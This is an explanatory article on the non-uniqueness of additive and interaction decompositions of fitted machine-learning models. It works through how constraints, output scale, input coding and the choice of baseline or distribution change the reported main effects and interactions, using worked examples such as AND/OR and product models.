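# Non-uniqueness of additive and interaction decompositions of a learned function

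## What it means to split a model into effects, and why the split is not unique

A functional decomposition rewrites a function of many inputs as a sum of simpler functions: a constant, a function of each input alone, a function of each pair of inputs, and so on up to a function of all the inputs at once. Statisticians have used such sums since the first half of the twentieth century, and researchers in interpretable machine learning now use them to explain trained models that nobody can understand by reading the weights. But every function has infinitely many decompositions of this kind. The effect of an input may rise in one decomposition and fall in another, even though both add up to the same model. So someone who reports "the effect of age" in a model, or "the interaction of age and income", has chosen one decomposition out of many, perhaps without realizing it.

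### The sum and its components

Write f for the fitted model, or learned function: the rule that training has produced, which takes d inputs x1, …, xd and returns a number, say a house price or a risk score. Training is over, and f stays fixed throughout. A decomposition of f is an equation

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S),

where the sum runs over all subsets S of the inputs and the component f_S depends only on the inputs in S. A set of d inputs has 2^d subsets, so there are 2^d components. For two inputs the equation reads

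f(x1, x2) = f0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f12(x1, x2).

Here f0 is the constant. A component that depends on one input is a main effect, and a component that depends on two or more is an interaction. The order of an interaction is its number of inputs. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the same names, but *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) calls every component an interaction, including main effects.

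The number of components grows fast with the number of inputs. Ten inputs give 1,024 components: the constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairwise interactions and 968 interactions of order three or more. *SCAN* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) points out that 700 inputs already give about 245,000 pairs. Many model builders therefore keep only the low-order components. A generalized additive model (GAM) has only a constant and main effects, and a GA2M adds some pairwise interactions. Both are already written as sums when training ends, whereas the analyst has to compute a neural network's components afterwards. Non-uniqueness affects both GA2Ms and neural networks.

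People split a model into effects because they can plot a function of one input as a curve and a function of two as a surface. Schonlau and Welch, in *Screening the Input Variables to a Computer Model Via Analysis of Variance*, recommend effects for this reason to engineers whose simulation codes have tens or hundreds of inputs. The plots also help with debugging. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, recall a GAM trained on medical records in which having asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, a pattern a doctor would want to question before anyone used the model. Auditors can also use the components to reduce a model's bias. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* proposes deleting every component that includes a protected feature.

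### Moving an effect without changing a prediction

Take any function g of x1 alone. Add it to the main effect of x1 and subtract it from the interaction:

f(x1, x2) = f0 + [f1(x1) + g(x1)] + f2(x2) + [f12(x1, x2) − g(x1)].

The two copies of g cancel at every input, so no prediction changes. Any function can serve as g, including a straight line, a step or a wild oscillation, and the curve that the analyst plots as "the effect of x1" changes with the choice of g. The same method works for x2, and with three inputs it also works between the three-way interaction and any pairwise interaction.

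Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *pureGAM*, take the trick to its limit with g = −f1. The main effect of x1 is then zero everywhere, and the interaction contains all of it. A milder choice can be just as misleading. Park and colleagues give the example

x1 + x2 + x1·x2 = −x1 + x2 + x1·(x2 + 2),

which is the case g(x1) = −2·x1. On the left the main effect of x1 has slope +1, and on the right it has slope −1. Park and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret the raw components of their own network directly, and they convert them to a standard form after training.

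Interactions create this freedom. Suppose a GAM on two inputs had two versions, f1 + f2 and h1 + h2, that agreed at every combination of inputs. Then f1 − h1 would equal h2 − f2. The left side depends only on x1 and the right side only on x2, so both must be constant. The curves in a pure GAM can therefore shift up or down, with the constant term offsetting the shift, but they cannot change shape. Once the model contains f12, the shape of f1 is no longer fixed, because any function of x1 added to f1 can be subtracted from f12.

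For binary inputs, one can count exactly how much freedom there is in choosing a decomposition. If x1 and x2 each take the values 0 and 1, the constant is one number, each main effect is a table of two numbers, and the interaction is a table of four. These 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9 entries have to reproduce only four outputs, which leaves five free directions. The constant and the two main-effect tables can hold any five numbers, and the decomposition is still correct if each cell of the interaction table holds the output minus the constant and the two main effects. With d binary inputs, the tables have 3^d entries for 2^d outputs, so ten inputs leave 58,025 free directions. With continuous inputs, the number is infinite.

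### AND, OR and the table they share

The Boolean function AND equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and equals 0 otherwise. Here are three decompositions of it.

| Constant | Main effect of x1 (at 0, at 1) | Main effect of x2 (at 0, at 1) | Interaction at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |

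An analyst with just the top row would conclude that the inputs matter only in combination. The middle row suggests that each input raises the output on its own and that the interaction is negative. The interaction table in that row is the negative of OR's table, because AND = x1 + x2 − OR.

The bottom row has the most regular interaction, and a little algebra shows where it comes from. Let X be the table that equals +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they are equal, which is XOR ("exclusive or") coded around zero. As a formula, X = −4·(x1 − ½)·(x2 − ½). AND is the product x1·x2, and writing each input as (x1 − ½) + ½ and (x2 − ½) + ½ and multiplying out gives

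AND = 0.25 + 0.5·(x1 − ½) + 0.5·(x2 − ½) − 0.25·X.

Since OR = x1 + x2 − x1·x2, the same substitution gives

OR = 0.75 + 0.5·(x1 − ½) + 0.5·(x2 − ½) + 0.25·X.

So in this form AND and OR have identical main effects, and their interactions are the same XOR-type table of size 0.25 with opposite signs. What sounds like two different kinds of interaction is one kind, plus a different constant and a sign. Lengerich and colleagues use this identity to open their case against reading interaction tables at face value. (Anyone checking the algebra against the proceedings text of Lengerich and colleagues will find a constant of 0.75 for AND. That is a slip, because AND averages 0.25 over its four cells.)

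### The product model

The same thing happens in the most familiar interaction model in statistics, a linear model with a product term:

f(x1, x2) = a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2,

where d is now a coefficient and not the number of inputs. Given enough data, a regression determines a, b, c and d uniquely, so the model looks safe. But for any two numbers α and β the same function equals

(a − d·α·β) + (b + d·β)·x1 + (c + d·α)·x2 + d·(x1 − α)·(x2 − β).

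Setting α = β = 0 gives the familiar form, in which the coefficient b is the slope in x1 when x2 equals zero. Zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale of x2 or a value that x2 never takes.

Lengerich and colleagues work through the case a = 0 and b = c = d = 1. With α = β = −1, both main effects vanish and the function becomes −1 + (x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1). If the inputs are independent standard normal variables, the product term accounts for a third of the output's variance in the familiar form and all of it in the rewritten form.

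Requiring the constant to equal the average prediction is a mild and natural condition, but it does not determine α and β. Lengerich and colleagues note that if both inputs have mean zero and covariance ρ, this condition reduces to α·β = −ρ, which is one equation in two unknowns. Even with uncorrelated inputs, an analyst could set α = 0 and choose any value for β, giving x1 a main effect of any slope.

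A slightly different product model will serve as a running example:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2.

Setting a = 0, b = c = 1 and d = 2 in the general formula gives a family of decompositions, four of which are shown below.

| α = β | Constant | Slope of each main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2·x1·x2 |
| ½ | −½ | 2 | 2·(x1 − ½)·(x2 − ½) |
| −½ | −½ | 0 | 2·(x1 + ½)·(x2 + ½) |
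| −1 | −2 | −1 | 2·(x1 + 1)·(x2 + 1) |

Every row gives the same value at every input, for example 4 at x1 = x2 = 1. The coefficient of the product is 2 in every row, but the main effects can be positive, zero or negative.

In the audit described earlier, suppose x1 is the protected feature and the auditor deletes every component that includes it. The remaining model depends on the decomposition. Starting from α = β = 0, it is x2. Starting from α = β = ½, it is −½ + 2·x2. Starting from α = β = −½, it is the constant −½, which ignores x2 as well. Starting from α = β = −1, it is −2 − x2, which reverses the sign of x2's effect. The instruction to remove the components that contain x1 is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the decomposition. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* does use one particular decomposition, but an auditor who applied its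 method to whatever components a GA2M returned could end up with any of these four models.

### A constraint makes the split unique

The function f gives no reason to prefer one row of these tables over another, so the analyst has to add conditions that the components must satisfy to get a single answer. For two binary inputs, this takes five independent equations, one for each free direction counted above.

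One way to supply them is to require that each main effect average to zero over its two values, and that every row and column of the interaction table average to zero. The main effects contribute one equation each. The rows and columns contribute four, but any three imply the fourth, so there are five independent equations in total. For AND, with the four input combinations equally likely, these equations have exactly one solution, the bottom row of the AND table. Another way is to require that a component be zero whenever any of its inputs equals 0. This also gives one equation per main effect and three for the interaction, and the only solution is the top row. For AND, x1 therefore has a main effect under the first rule but not under the second.

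Authors use several names for conditions of the averaging type. *SAILS* (2026) calls them vanishing conditions, Lengerich and colleagues speak of integrate-to-zero restrictions, and Sun and colleagues speak of pureness. Averages also need a distribution to average over, which is a second decision inside the first. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, show how much can hang on it with a standard test function,

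sin(x1)·(1 + b·x3⁴) + a·sin²(x2).

When all inputs are uniform between −π and π, x3 has no main effect because sin(x1) averages to zero. If the inputs are instead uniform between 0 and π, sin(x1) averages to 2/π, and x3 has a main effect proportional to b.

Predictive accuracy cannot help the analyst choose a constraint. For a fixed f, every decomposition adds up to the same function. For training, Sun and colleagues prove that imposing their pureness condition on a model with interactions up to a given order does not change the lowest achievable squared error. The choice must therefore depend on what the analyst wants to know.

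Lengerich and colleagues argue for the functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), the decomposition that averages over the other inputs. Their reason is parsimony, meaning that an interaction should contain only the variation that no smaller set of inputs can express. This seems a good default for someone who wants simple plots, and it is more precise than a general preference for main effects over interactions. Such a preference would rule out the top row of the AND table, which has no main effects, but would not decide between the other two. The default is not neutral, though, because Lengerich and colleagues report that the choice of distribution can change the resulting effects, sometimes dramatically. An analyst who wants to know how a prediction departs from a particular reference case also has good reason to freeze inputs at that case instead of averaging.

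The constraints are much older than the models they are now applied to. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces the analysis of variance to Fisher and Mackenzie, who in 1923 divided the variance of a quantity on a finite grid among subsets of factors. Hoeffding extended the idea to functions of independent random inputs in 1948, in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*. Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 by a different route. According to Owen, Dick and Chen (2013), in *Higher order Sobol' indices*, he expanded the function in simple step functions (Haar functions) and then grouped the terms that involve the same inputs. For correlated inputs, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, credit Stone (1994) with the condition that later authors used to make the components unique. Stone's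 paper, *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied approximations built from functions of a few variables each. In 2007 Hooker recast the condition as an optimization problem and applied it to machine learning models. In 2020 Lengerich and colleagues showed that popular GA2M and tree-based models return components that contradict their own standard form, and gave an algorithm, purification, to convert them to that form.

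### Rival models are a different problem

The non-uniqueness described so far concerns a single function f. People often confuse it with a separate problem, that several models may fit the same data about equally well but use the inputs differently. For example, if two inputs are highly correlated, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run a model that relies on the second. These models are different functions, so their predictions differ at some inputs. An analyst can find such an input by querying both models, and new data collected there could favour one of them. Two decompositions of the same f give the same prediction at every input, so no query or amount of data can distinguish them.

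Whether both difficulties matter depends on the question. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) considers a person whom a model has turned down for a loan, and argues that the explanation should use only the deployed model. Rival models are then irrelevant, but the deployed one can still be decomposed in many ways. A scientist who wants to use the model to learn about the world faces both difficulties.

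If two training runs of a GA2M return different curves for age, the runs may have learned different functions, or they may have learned the same function and divided it differently between the age curve and the interactions that involve age. The curves alone are not enough to tell which. To distinguish the two cases, one can compare the models' predictions, or convert both models to the same constraint, with the same distribution, and then compare the curves.

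## Fixing the output scale and the input variables

The decomposition f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S) depends on what number f returns and what the inputs x1, …, xd are, so an analyst has to settle both before choosing a constraint. A classifier can return a probability, the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) or a yes/no decision. A house-price model can return a price or the logarithm of a price. Switching between these can create or remove an interaction without changing what the model has learned. Software often makes the choice by default. For example, in *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial for the popular explanation library SHAP, the values are in log-odds because the model is a logistic regression.

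### One classifier on several scales

Most classifiers compute a score s and then turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A classifier with two binary inputs and log-odds −3 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 is a GAM on the log-odds scale, with no interaction. But raising x1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.22 to the probability when x2 = 0 and 0.46 when x2 = 1. The gap of 0.24 is the mixed difference, which is the output at (1,1), minus the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), plus the output at (0,0). Main effects cancel out of the mixed difference, so if it is nonzero, no sum of main effects can reproduce the output.

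| Output | At (0,0) | At (0,1) and (1,0) | At (1,1) | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.24 |
| Log of the probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |
| Decision, "yes" above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decision, "yes" above 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Even the sign of the interaction depends on the output scale. On the probability scale, the two inputs seem to reinforce each other. On the log-probability scale, each seems to weaken the other's effect, because changing x1 from 0 to 1 multiplies the probability by 5.7 when x2 = 0 but by only 2.7 when x2 = 1. The two decision rules also differ in sign, since the interaction is positive for AND and negative for OR.

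The mixed difference in probability also depends on the intercept. It is zero with an intercept of −2 in place of −3, and −0.24 with −1. The sigmoid is steepest at a probability of one half, so the sign depends on whether the second input moves the case towards that steep part or past it. A bank that adjusted only the intercept, to suit a population with more defaults, could reverse the interaction in probability.

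A logistic GAM with no interaction terms is additive on the log-odds scale. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) defines this class of models as a sigmoid applied to a sum of one-input functions. The class includes the Explainable Boosting Machine, a popular GAM with piecewise-constant curves.

Suppose a garden multiplies a house's predicted price by 1.1 and a second bathroom multiplies it by 1.2. The logarithm of the predicted price is then additive in these two features, but the price itself is not. If the predicted price is 200,000 euros with neither feature, the garden adds 20,000 euros without the second bathroom and 24,000 euros with it.

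Lengerich and colleagues turned the scale gradually. They drew X1 and X2 uniformly from (0, 1], generated

Y = (1 − λ)·log(X1·X2) + λ·X1·X2,

and decomposed the result with their purification algorithm. At λ = 0 the interaction disappeared and the main effects were logarithmic. As λ rose the interaction returned, always with the same XOR-like pattern but stronger, and at λ = 1 the main effects were straight lines. For every λ, Y is an increasing function of the product X1·X2, so all these models rank the inputs identically.

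In the functional ANOVA, the interaction is λ·(x1 − ½)·(x2 − ½), and the main effect of x1 is (1 − λ)·(log x1 + 1) + (λ/2)·(x1 − ½). The interaction accounts for one seventh of the variance at λ = 1 but only about 0.3% at λ = ½, because the logarithm varies much more than the product. An analyst who ranked interactions by variance would probably discard this one at λ = ½.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

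Berrington de González and Cox, in *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the model additive. The running example f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 has a removable interaction as long as both inputs stay above −½. Since

1 + 2f = (1 + 2·x1)·(1 + 2·x2),

the logarithm of 1 + 2f is a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, in *Interactions and computer experiments*, give the general condition, which goes back to the statistician Henry Scheffé. For a smooth function of two inputs, the mixed second derivative must equal ω(f) times the product of the two slopes, where ω depends on the inputs only through the value of f. In the example the mixed derivative is 2, the slopes are 1 + 2·x2 and 1 + 2·x1, and ω(f) = 2/(1 + 2f).

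If x1 also ranges below −½, the slope in x2, which is 1 + 2·x1, changes sign at x1 = −½. An increasing transformation of the output preserves the direction of each input's effect, and in an additive model that direction cannot depend on another input. So no increasing transformation can remove this interaction. Berrington de González and Cox note that if a treatment helps men on average and harms women, no choice of outcome scale will remove its interaction with gender.

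A reversal is sufficient, but not necessary, for an interaction to remain under every strictly increasing transformation of the output. AND has no reversal, yet its interaction persists because its output takes only two values, and such a transformation can change the gap between them but not close it.

### Choosing a scale

The main argument for log-odds is that logistic models and most boosted-tree classifiers add up their terms on this scale during training. A decomposition of the log-odds therefore tends to be short, and changing the intercept alters only the constant. A random forest usually averages probabilities over its trees, which is a reason to use probability there instead. The drawback of log-odds is that few people find them intuitive. In the table, a main effect of 2 changed the probability by 22 percentage points for one case and 46 for another.

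Decisions usually depend on probabilities or on money. If a lender loses the whole of a 10,000-euro loan on default, those two cases differ in expected loss by 2,200 and 4,600 euros, and the lender has to plan for that difference whether or not the log-odds are additive. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) replaces the sigmoid with a linear function so that coefficients are in probability units. This makes the coefficients easier to read, but they describe the new model, which assigns different probabilities from the original.

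The choice of output scale also affects how much credit each input gets. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that one model's most important features rank differently for log-odds than for probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, explain why this happens in a model with two independent, normally distributed inputs and no interaction in the score. They use Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction into a share for each input.

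Suppose a probit model, which uses the normal distribution function in place of the sigmoid, has an intercept and two coefficients all equal to 1, and its inputs have mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 1. For a person who is average on both inputs, both Shapley values are zero on the score scale. On the probability scale, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give 0.135 and 0.048. This person's probability is 0.84, whereas the average probability is 0.66, because averaging a curved function is not the same as evaluating it at the average. The two Shapley values must sum to this gap of 0.18, even though both inputs are at their means.

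Even in log-odds, the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after converting from probabilities. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure how much the log-odds of default change when a lender learns one part of an applicant's record, given the rest. They average the probabilities before converting to log-odds. If the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance, depending on the unknown part, their average is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.05.

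Averaging the probabilities before taking log-odds reintroduces an interaction for the classifier in the table, even though its log-odds are additive. If the four input combinations are equally likely, the log-odds of the average probability are −0.71 when neither input is known, 0 when only x1 = 1 or only x2 = 1 is known, and 1 when both are known. Each input alone raises the log-odds by 0.71, which leaves 0.29 of the total increase of 1.71 for the interaction.

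Subject knowledge can sometimes rule a scale out. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) notes that a cube root may suit an outcome in cubic centimetres but not one in dollars. Test scores may have no natural scale. Survey answers about wellbeing raise a similar problem, and for these *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that analysts routinely report how robust their results are to monotone transformations of the outcome.

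### Trying the interaction on a second scale

To test whether a claimed interaction depends on the output scale, an analyst can keep the fitted model fixed, convert its output to another scale, decompose it again under the same constraint and distribution, and check whether the interaction remains with the same sign. The two scales would normally be log-odds and probability for a classifier, and price and its logarithm for a price model. Because the units differ, the analyst should compare the interaction with the main effects on each scale rather than compare its size across scales.

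The classifier in the table fails the two-scale check. With equally likely combinations, the functional ANOVA gives main effects of ±1 and no interaction in log-odds, but main effects of ±0.17 and an interaction of ±0.06 in probability. A report can still include the interaction, but only as a claim about probabilities. Adding a product term, so that the log-odds are −3 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 2·x1·x2, gives mixed differences of 2 in log-odds and 0.46 in probability. This interaction passes, although its mixed difference is negative (−0.47) on the log-probability scale. Checking two scales is therefore only a screen, because an interaction holds on every scale only if no rescaling can remove it.

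Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the output scale when a new model is fitted on each scale. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, simulates 1,000 observations of y = exp(x1 + x2 + noise). A regression of log(y) gives a coefficient on x1·x2 of −0.018, indistinguishable from zero, while a regression of y gives a significant one. However, the two regressions are different fitted models, and with real data a discrepancy between them could also come from a poor fit.

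Scale also matters when evaluating a model's interactions against measured ones. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) considers models that predict the effect of combining experimental factors. A scientist then uses the prediction to compute a further quantity, the readout. If the readout is a nonlinear function of the prediction, a model can get the interaction right in its raw output but wrong in the readout.

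### Recoding a single variable

Some changes to the inputs are harmless. Replacing income by its logarithm changes the horizontal axis of the income curve but otherwise leaves the decomposition the same, provided that the reference point or distribution is converted too. Relabelling a binary input from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 also leaves the components unchanged, but it changes the effects that an analyst reads off regression coefficients. For AND, a regression on the 0/1 coding gives the top row of the earlier AND table, and a regression on the −1/+1 coding gives the bottom row. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the −1/+1 coding, called effect coding, corresponds to the functional ANOVA with uniform weights, so choosing a coding for the regression amounts to choosing a constraint.

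One-hot coding causes more trouble. It replaces a categorical variable by one binary indicator per category, and exactly one indicator equals 1 in any real row. Suppose a tree predicts 10 for red, 6 for green and 1 for blue, and tests for red first. As a function of the indicators r and g it is

1 + 9·r + 5·g − 5·r·g.

The product is zero for every real object, since nothing in the data is both red and green. But a decomposition that varies r and g independently will include an interaction between them. If the tree tests for green first, the coefficient of the product is −9 instead of −5, although the predictions for all three colours are the same. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, call such terms fictitious interactions. Treating colour as one input with three values removes them.

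Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, took this route with a random forest trained on census data to predict income. The explanation methods worked with 12 variables, and one-hot coding then expanded these into the 106 columns that the forest received. Otherwise occupation alone would have received 15 separate scores.

Coarser coding differs because it discards information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) found in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that binning age or merging race categories could change Shapley-based importance substantially. For one person, age dropped from first place to fifth. Patel tested six ways of binning age on the frozen forest, replacing each age with the midpoint of its bin and explaining the same 120 people each time. In all six, the Shapley value for age changed by more than the method's sampling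 noise, while the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people.

The rankings barely changed in Patel's experiment, where the median rank correlation was above 0.979. With 12 inputs, moving one input two places gives a correlation of about 0.979, while moving one from first to fifth gives 0.93. Hwang and colleagues found larger shifts. When age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. The two studies used different data and models, so an analyst cannot assume that binning will leave a ranking intact.

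Patel also shows that, for the Shapley method used, explaining the model with binned age is exactly the same as explaining the original model at the bin's midpoint, with the comparison data binned as well. Someone aged 30 therefore gets the explanation for a person of a slightly different age. The model's parameters don't change, but the analyst is now decomposing a function that is constant within each age bin.

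### Grouping and mixing variables

An analyst can also treat several variables as one input. If x1 and x2 become a single input with four values, AND is a main effect and no interaction remains. In general, the main effect of a group combines all the main effects and interactions among its members. Latitude and longitude are natural candidates for grouping, since people usually think of a location rather than a latitude alone.

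Sudjianto and Burakov group an applicant's credit limit, balance and utilization, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit. Changing one of the three alone would produce a record that no applicant could have. Separating them also distorts the measurement, because utilization adds no information once balance and limit are known, however heavily the model relies on it. A rule that depends only on whether utilization exceeds 80% is a main effect of utilization, but it becomes an interaction between balance and limit if the analyst describes the same applicants by those two variables.

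Mixing the variables can make interactions vanish without any grouping. Let u = x1 + x2 and v = x1 − x2. Then x1·x2 = (u² − v²)/4, which has no interaction between u and v, and the running example becomes

f = u + u²/2 − v²/2.

This change of variables rotates the axes by 45 degrees and rescales them. A suitable rotation removes all the interactions from any quadratic function, whatever the number of inputs. A rotation can also introduce interactions, since u² is a main effect of u but contains the product 2·x1·x2 in the original inputs.

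Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*, search for such rotations. They prove that if the mixed second derivative in two inputs is zero everywhere, every component containing both inputs is zero in both the functional ANOVA and the decomposition that freezes inputs at a chosen point. Their method therefore looks for a rotation that makes as many mixed derivatives zero as possible. It first uses the slopes of f at many points to discard directions in which f does not change. Then it uses the second derivatives to split the remaining directions into blocks that do not interact, and finally it tries to make more mixed derivatives zero within each block.

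This is valuable for numerical integration, where fewer and smaller terms save work, but it can make the function harder to explain. If x1 and x2 are two exam marks, a teacher can make sense of their sum u and difference v, but if they are age and income, u is a number of years plus a number of euros. Removing an interaction this way may also introduce dependence between the inputs. For example, if x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, u can equal 2 only if v = 0.

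## Choosing a reference: a baseline point or a distribution

After choosing the output and the inputs, an analyst must decide how to fill in the inputs that a component leaves out. For example, the main effect of age is a function of age alone, but the model also takes income as an input. The analyst can fix income at one value or average the output over a distribution of incomes. That value or distribution is the reference, and changing it can turn a rising age curve into a falling one. The simplest references treat each input separately, which suits independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, there is more than one way to average.

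### Removing one input at a time

Kuo, Sloan and colleagues (2010), in *On decompositions of multivariate functions*, give one formula that covers both freezing and averaging. For each input j, the analyst picks an operator P_j that turns a function into one that does not depend on x_j. Freezing sets x_j to a chosen value b_j. Averaging takes the mean over x_j's marginal distribution, holding the other inputs fixed. Both operators are linear, both leave a function unchanged if it does not depend on x_j, and the analyst can remove the inputs in any order and get the same result. The formula requires only these properties, so an analyst may freeze some inputs and average over the rest.

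Write P_−S f for what remains of f after removing every input outside S. The constant f0 is what remains after removing all of them. Every other component is what its inputs add to the components of smaller sets:

f_S = P_−S f − Σ f_T, summed over the strict subsets T of S.

Substituting this formula into itself gives a version without recursion:

f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · P_−T f, summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself,

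where |S| is the number of inputs in S. With two inputs, f1 = P2 f − P1P2 f and f12 = f − P1 f − P2 f + P1P2 f.

Each component vanishes under the operator of any of its own inputs, so P_j f_S = 0 whenever S contains j. No other decomposition has this property. Suppose that f = g0 + g1 + g2 + g12 also has it. Applying both operators removes every term except g0, so g0 = P1P2 f. Applying only P2 leaves g0 + g1 = P2 f, which determines g1. Applying only P1 determines g2 in the same way, and g12 is the remainder. With more inputs, the same argument determines the components one by one, starting with the smallest sets.

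The constraints that picked out rows of the earlier AND table are therefore instances of one condition. Freezing both inputs at 0 gives the top row, and averaging with equal weights gives the bottom row. No way of freezing or averaging the inputs one at a time gives the middle row, where the interaction still contains something that a main effect could express. (Kuo and colleagues also prove that no choice of operators gives f an interaction that it could do without.)

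### Freezing the inputs at a baseline

In the baseline decomposition the constant is f(b), the output at the baseline b. The main effect of x1 is the change in output when x1 alone moves away from the baseline, and the pairwise interaction is the mixed difference between the case and the baseline. Mase and colleagues point out that none of this requires independent inputs, or even random ones. For the running function f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the result is

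f(b) + (1 + 2·b2)·(x1 − b1) + (1 + 2·b1)·(x2 − b2) + 2·(x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2).

The numbers α and β in the product model, which seemed arbitrary, are the coordinates of the baseline. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for any linear model of two inputs with a product term. Four baselines split the prediction at x1 = x2 = 1 as follows.

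| Baseline | Constant | Slope of x1's main effect | Each main effect at (1, 1) | Interaction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 |
| (−½, −½) | −½ | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −2 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | +3 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 4 when the main effect is counted once for each input. An analyst using the first baseline would report that x1 raises this prediction, and one using the third would report that x1 lowers it. Both would be right about their own comparison, because raising x1 raises the output when x2 is 0 and lowers it when x2 is −1.

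In the last row the case is its own baseline, so there is no difference to explain. Even if only one input equals its baseline value, every component that includes that input is zero. An applicant with exactly the baseline income therefore gets a zero for income and for every interaction with income, however much the model depends on income.

For AND with baseline (0, 0), x2 is held at 0, so raising x1 from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 and the main effect of x1 is constant. With baseline (1, 1), x2 is held at 1, so the same change raises both the output and the main effect by 1. The interaction is nonzero only at the corner opposite the baseline. It equals 1 at (1, 1) under the first baseline and 1 at (0, 0) under the second, even though AND is 0 there.

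### Averaging over a distribution

If every P_j averages over its input and the inputs are independent, the formula gives the functional ANOVA. The constant is the mean output, and the main effect of x1 is the mean output at a given x1 minus that constant.

For AND, the step in the main effect of x1 becomes P(X2 = 1), because x1 changes the output only when x2 is 1. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean credit record. Under this same rule, the main effect of a job has a step of 0.9 if 90% of applicants have a clean record and 0.1 if 10% do.

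More generally, the difference between two points on an averaged main effect is the average of the differences obtained by holding the other inputs fixed at each of their possible values. Opposite effects can therefore cancel, so a flat main effect is weak evidence that an input does not matter. In the running function, if x2 is normal with mean −½, half of its values give x1 a positive slope and half a negative one, and the averaged curve is flat.

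Averaging the running function over x2 replaces x2 by its mean, so the functional ANOVA with means (m1, m2) has the same components as the baseline decomposition at (m1, m2). Means of 0, −½ and −1 again give slopes of +1, 0 and −1. Fumagalli and colleagues prove this equality for independent inputs and any multilinear function (one that is a straight line in each input when the others stay fixed).

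It fails even for simple functions outside that class. For x1·x2² with standard normal inputs, fixing x2 at its mean of 0 gives x1 no main effect, while averaging over x2 gives it a slope of 1. The failure is less obvious with tree models. For binary inputs with P(X2 = 1) = 0.3, the formula x1·x2 returns 0.3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0.3, but a decision tree that computes AND by splitting each input at ½ returns 0 there. The two models agree on every input that can occur, yet a baseline at the column means gives x1 a step of 0.3 in the formula and no step in the tree. Averaging gives 0.3 for both. Mase and colleagues note that a baseline made of column means is usually not a real data point, which is a good reason to avoid it for binary inputs.

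### Splitting the variance

With independent inputs, the functional ANOVA also divides up the variance of the output:

Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S), summed over all non-empty sets S.

This works because different components are uncorrelated. For example, averaging the product of f1 and f12 over x2 first leaves f1 times the average of f12 over x2, which is zero. Any two different sets of inputs differ in at least one input, and averaging over that input first also gives zero. Dividing each term by the total variance gives the share due to each main effect and interaction.

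The components of a baseline decomposition are generally correlated, so their variances do not sum to the variance of the output. With both inputs of the running function uniform between 0 and 1, the baseline (0, 0) gives the components x1, x2 and 2·x1·x2, with variances of 3/36, 3/36 and 7/36. These sum to 13/36, and covariances contribute the other 12/36 of the output's variance of 25/36. Ranking the components by variance would put the interaction first. In the functional ANOVA of the same function under the same distribution, the interaction has only 1/25 of the variance and each main effect has 12/25.

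The shares depend heavily on the distribution. In the table below, both inputs have the distribution shown and are independent.

| Distribution of each input | Slope of each main effect | Share of each main effect | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | +2 | 48% | 4% |
| Normal, mean 0, variance ¼ | +1 | 33% | 33% |
| Normal, mean 0, variance 1 | +1 | 17% | 67% |
| Normal, mean −½, variance 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
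| Normal, mean −1, variance 1 | −1 | 17% | 67% |

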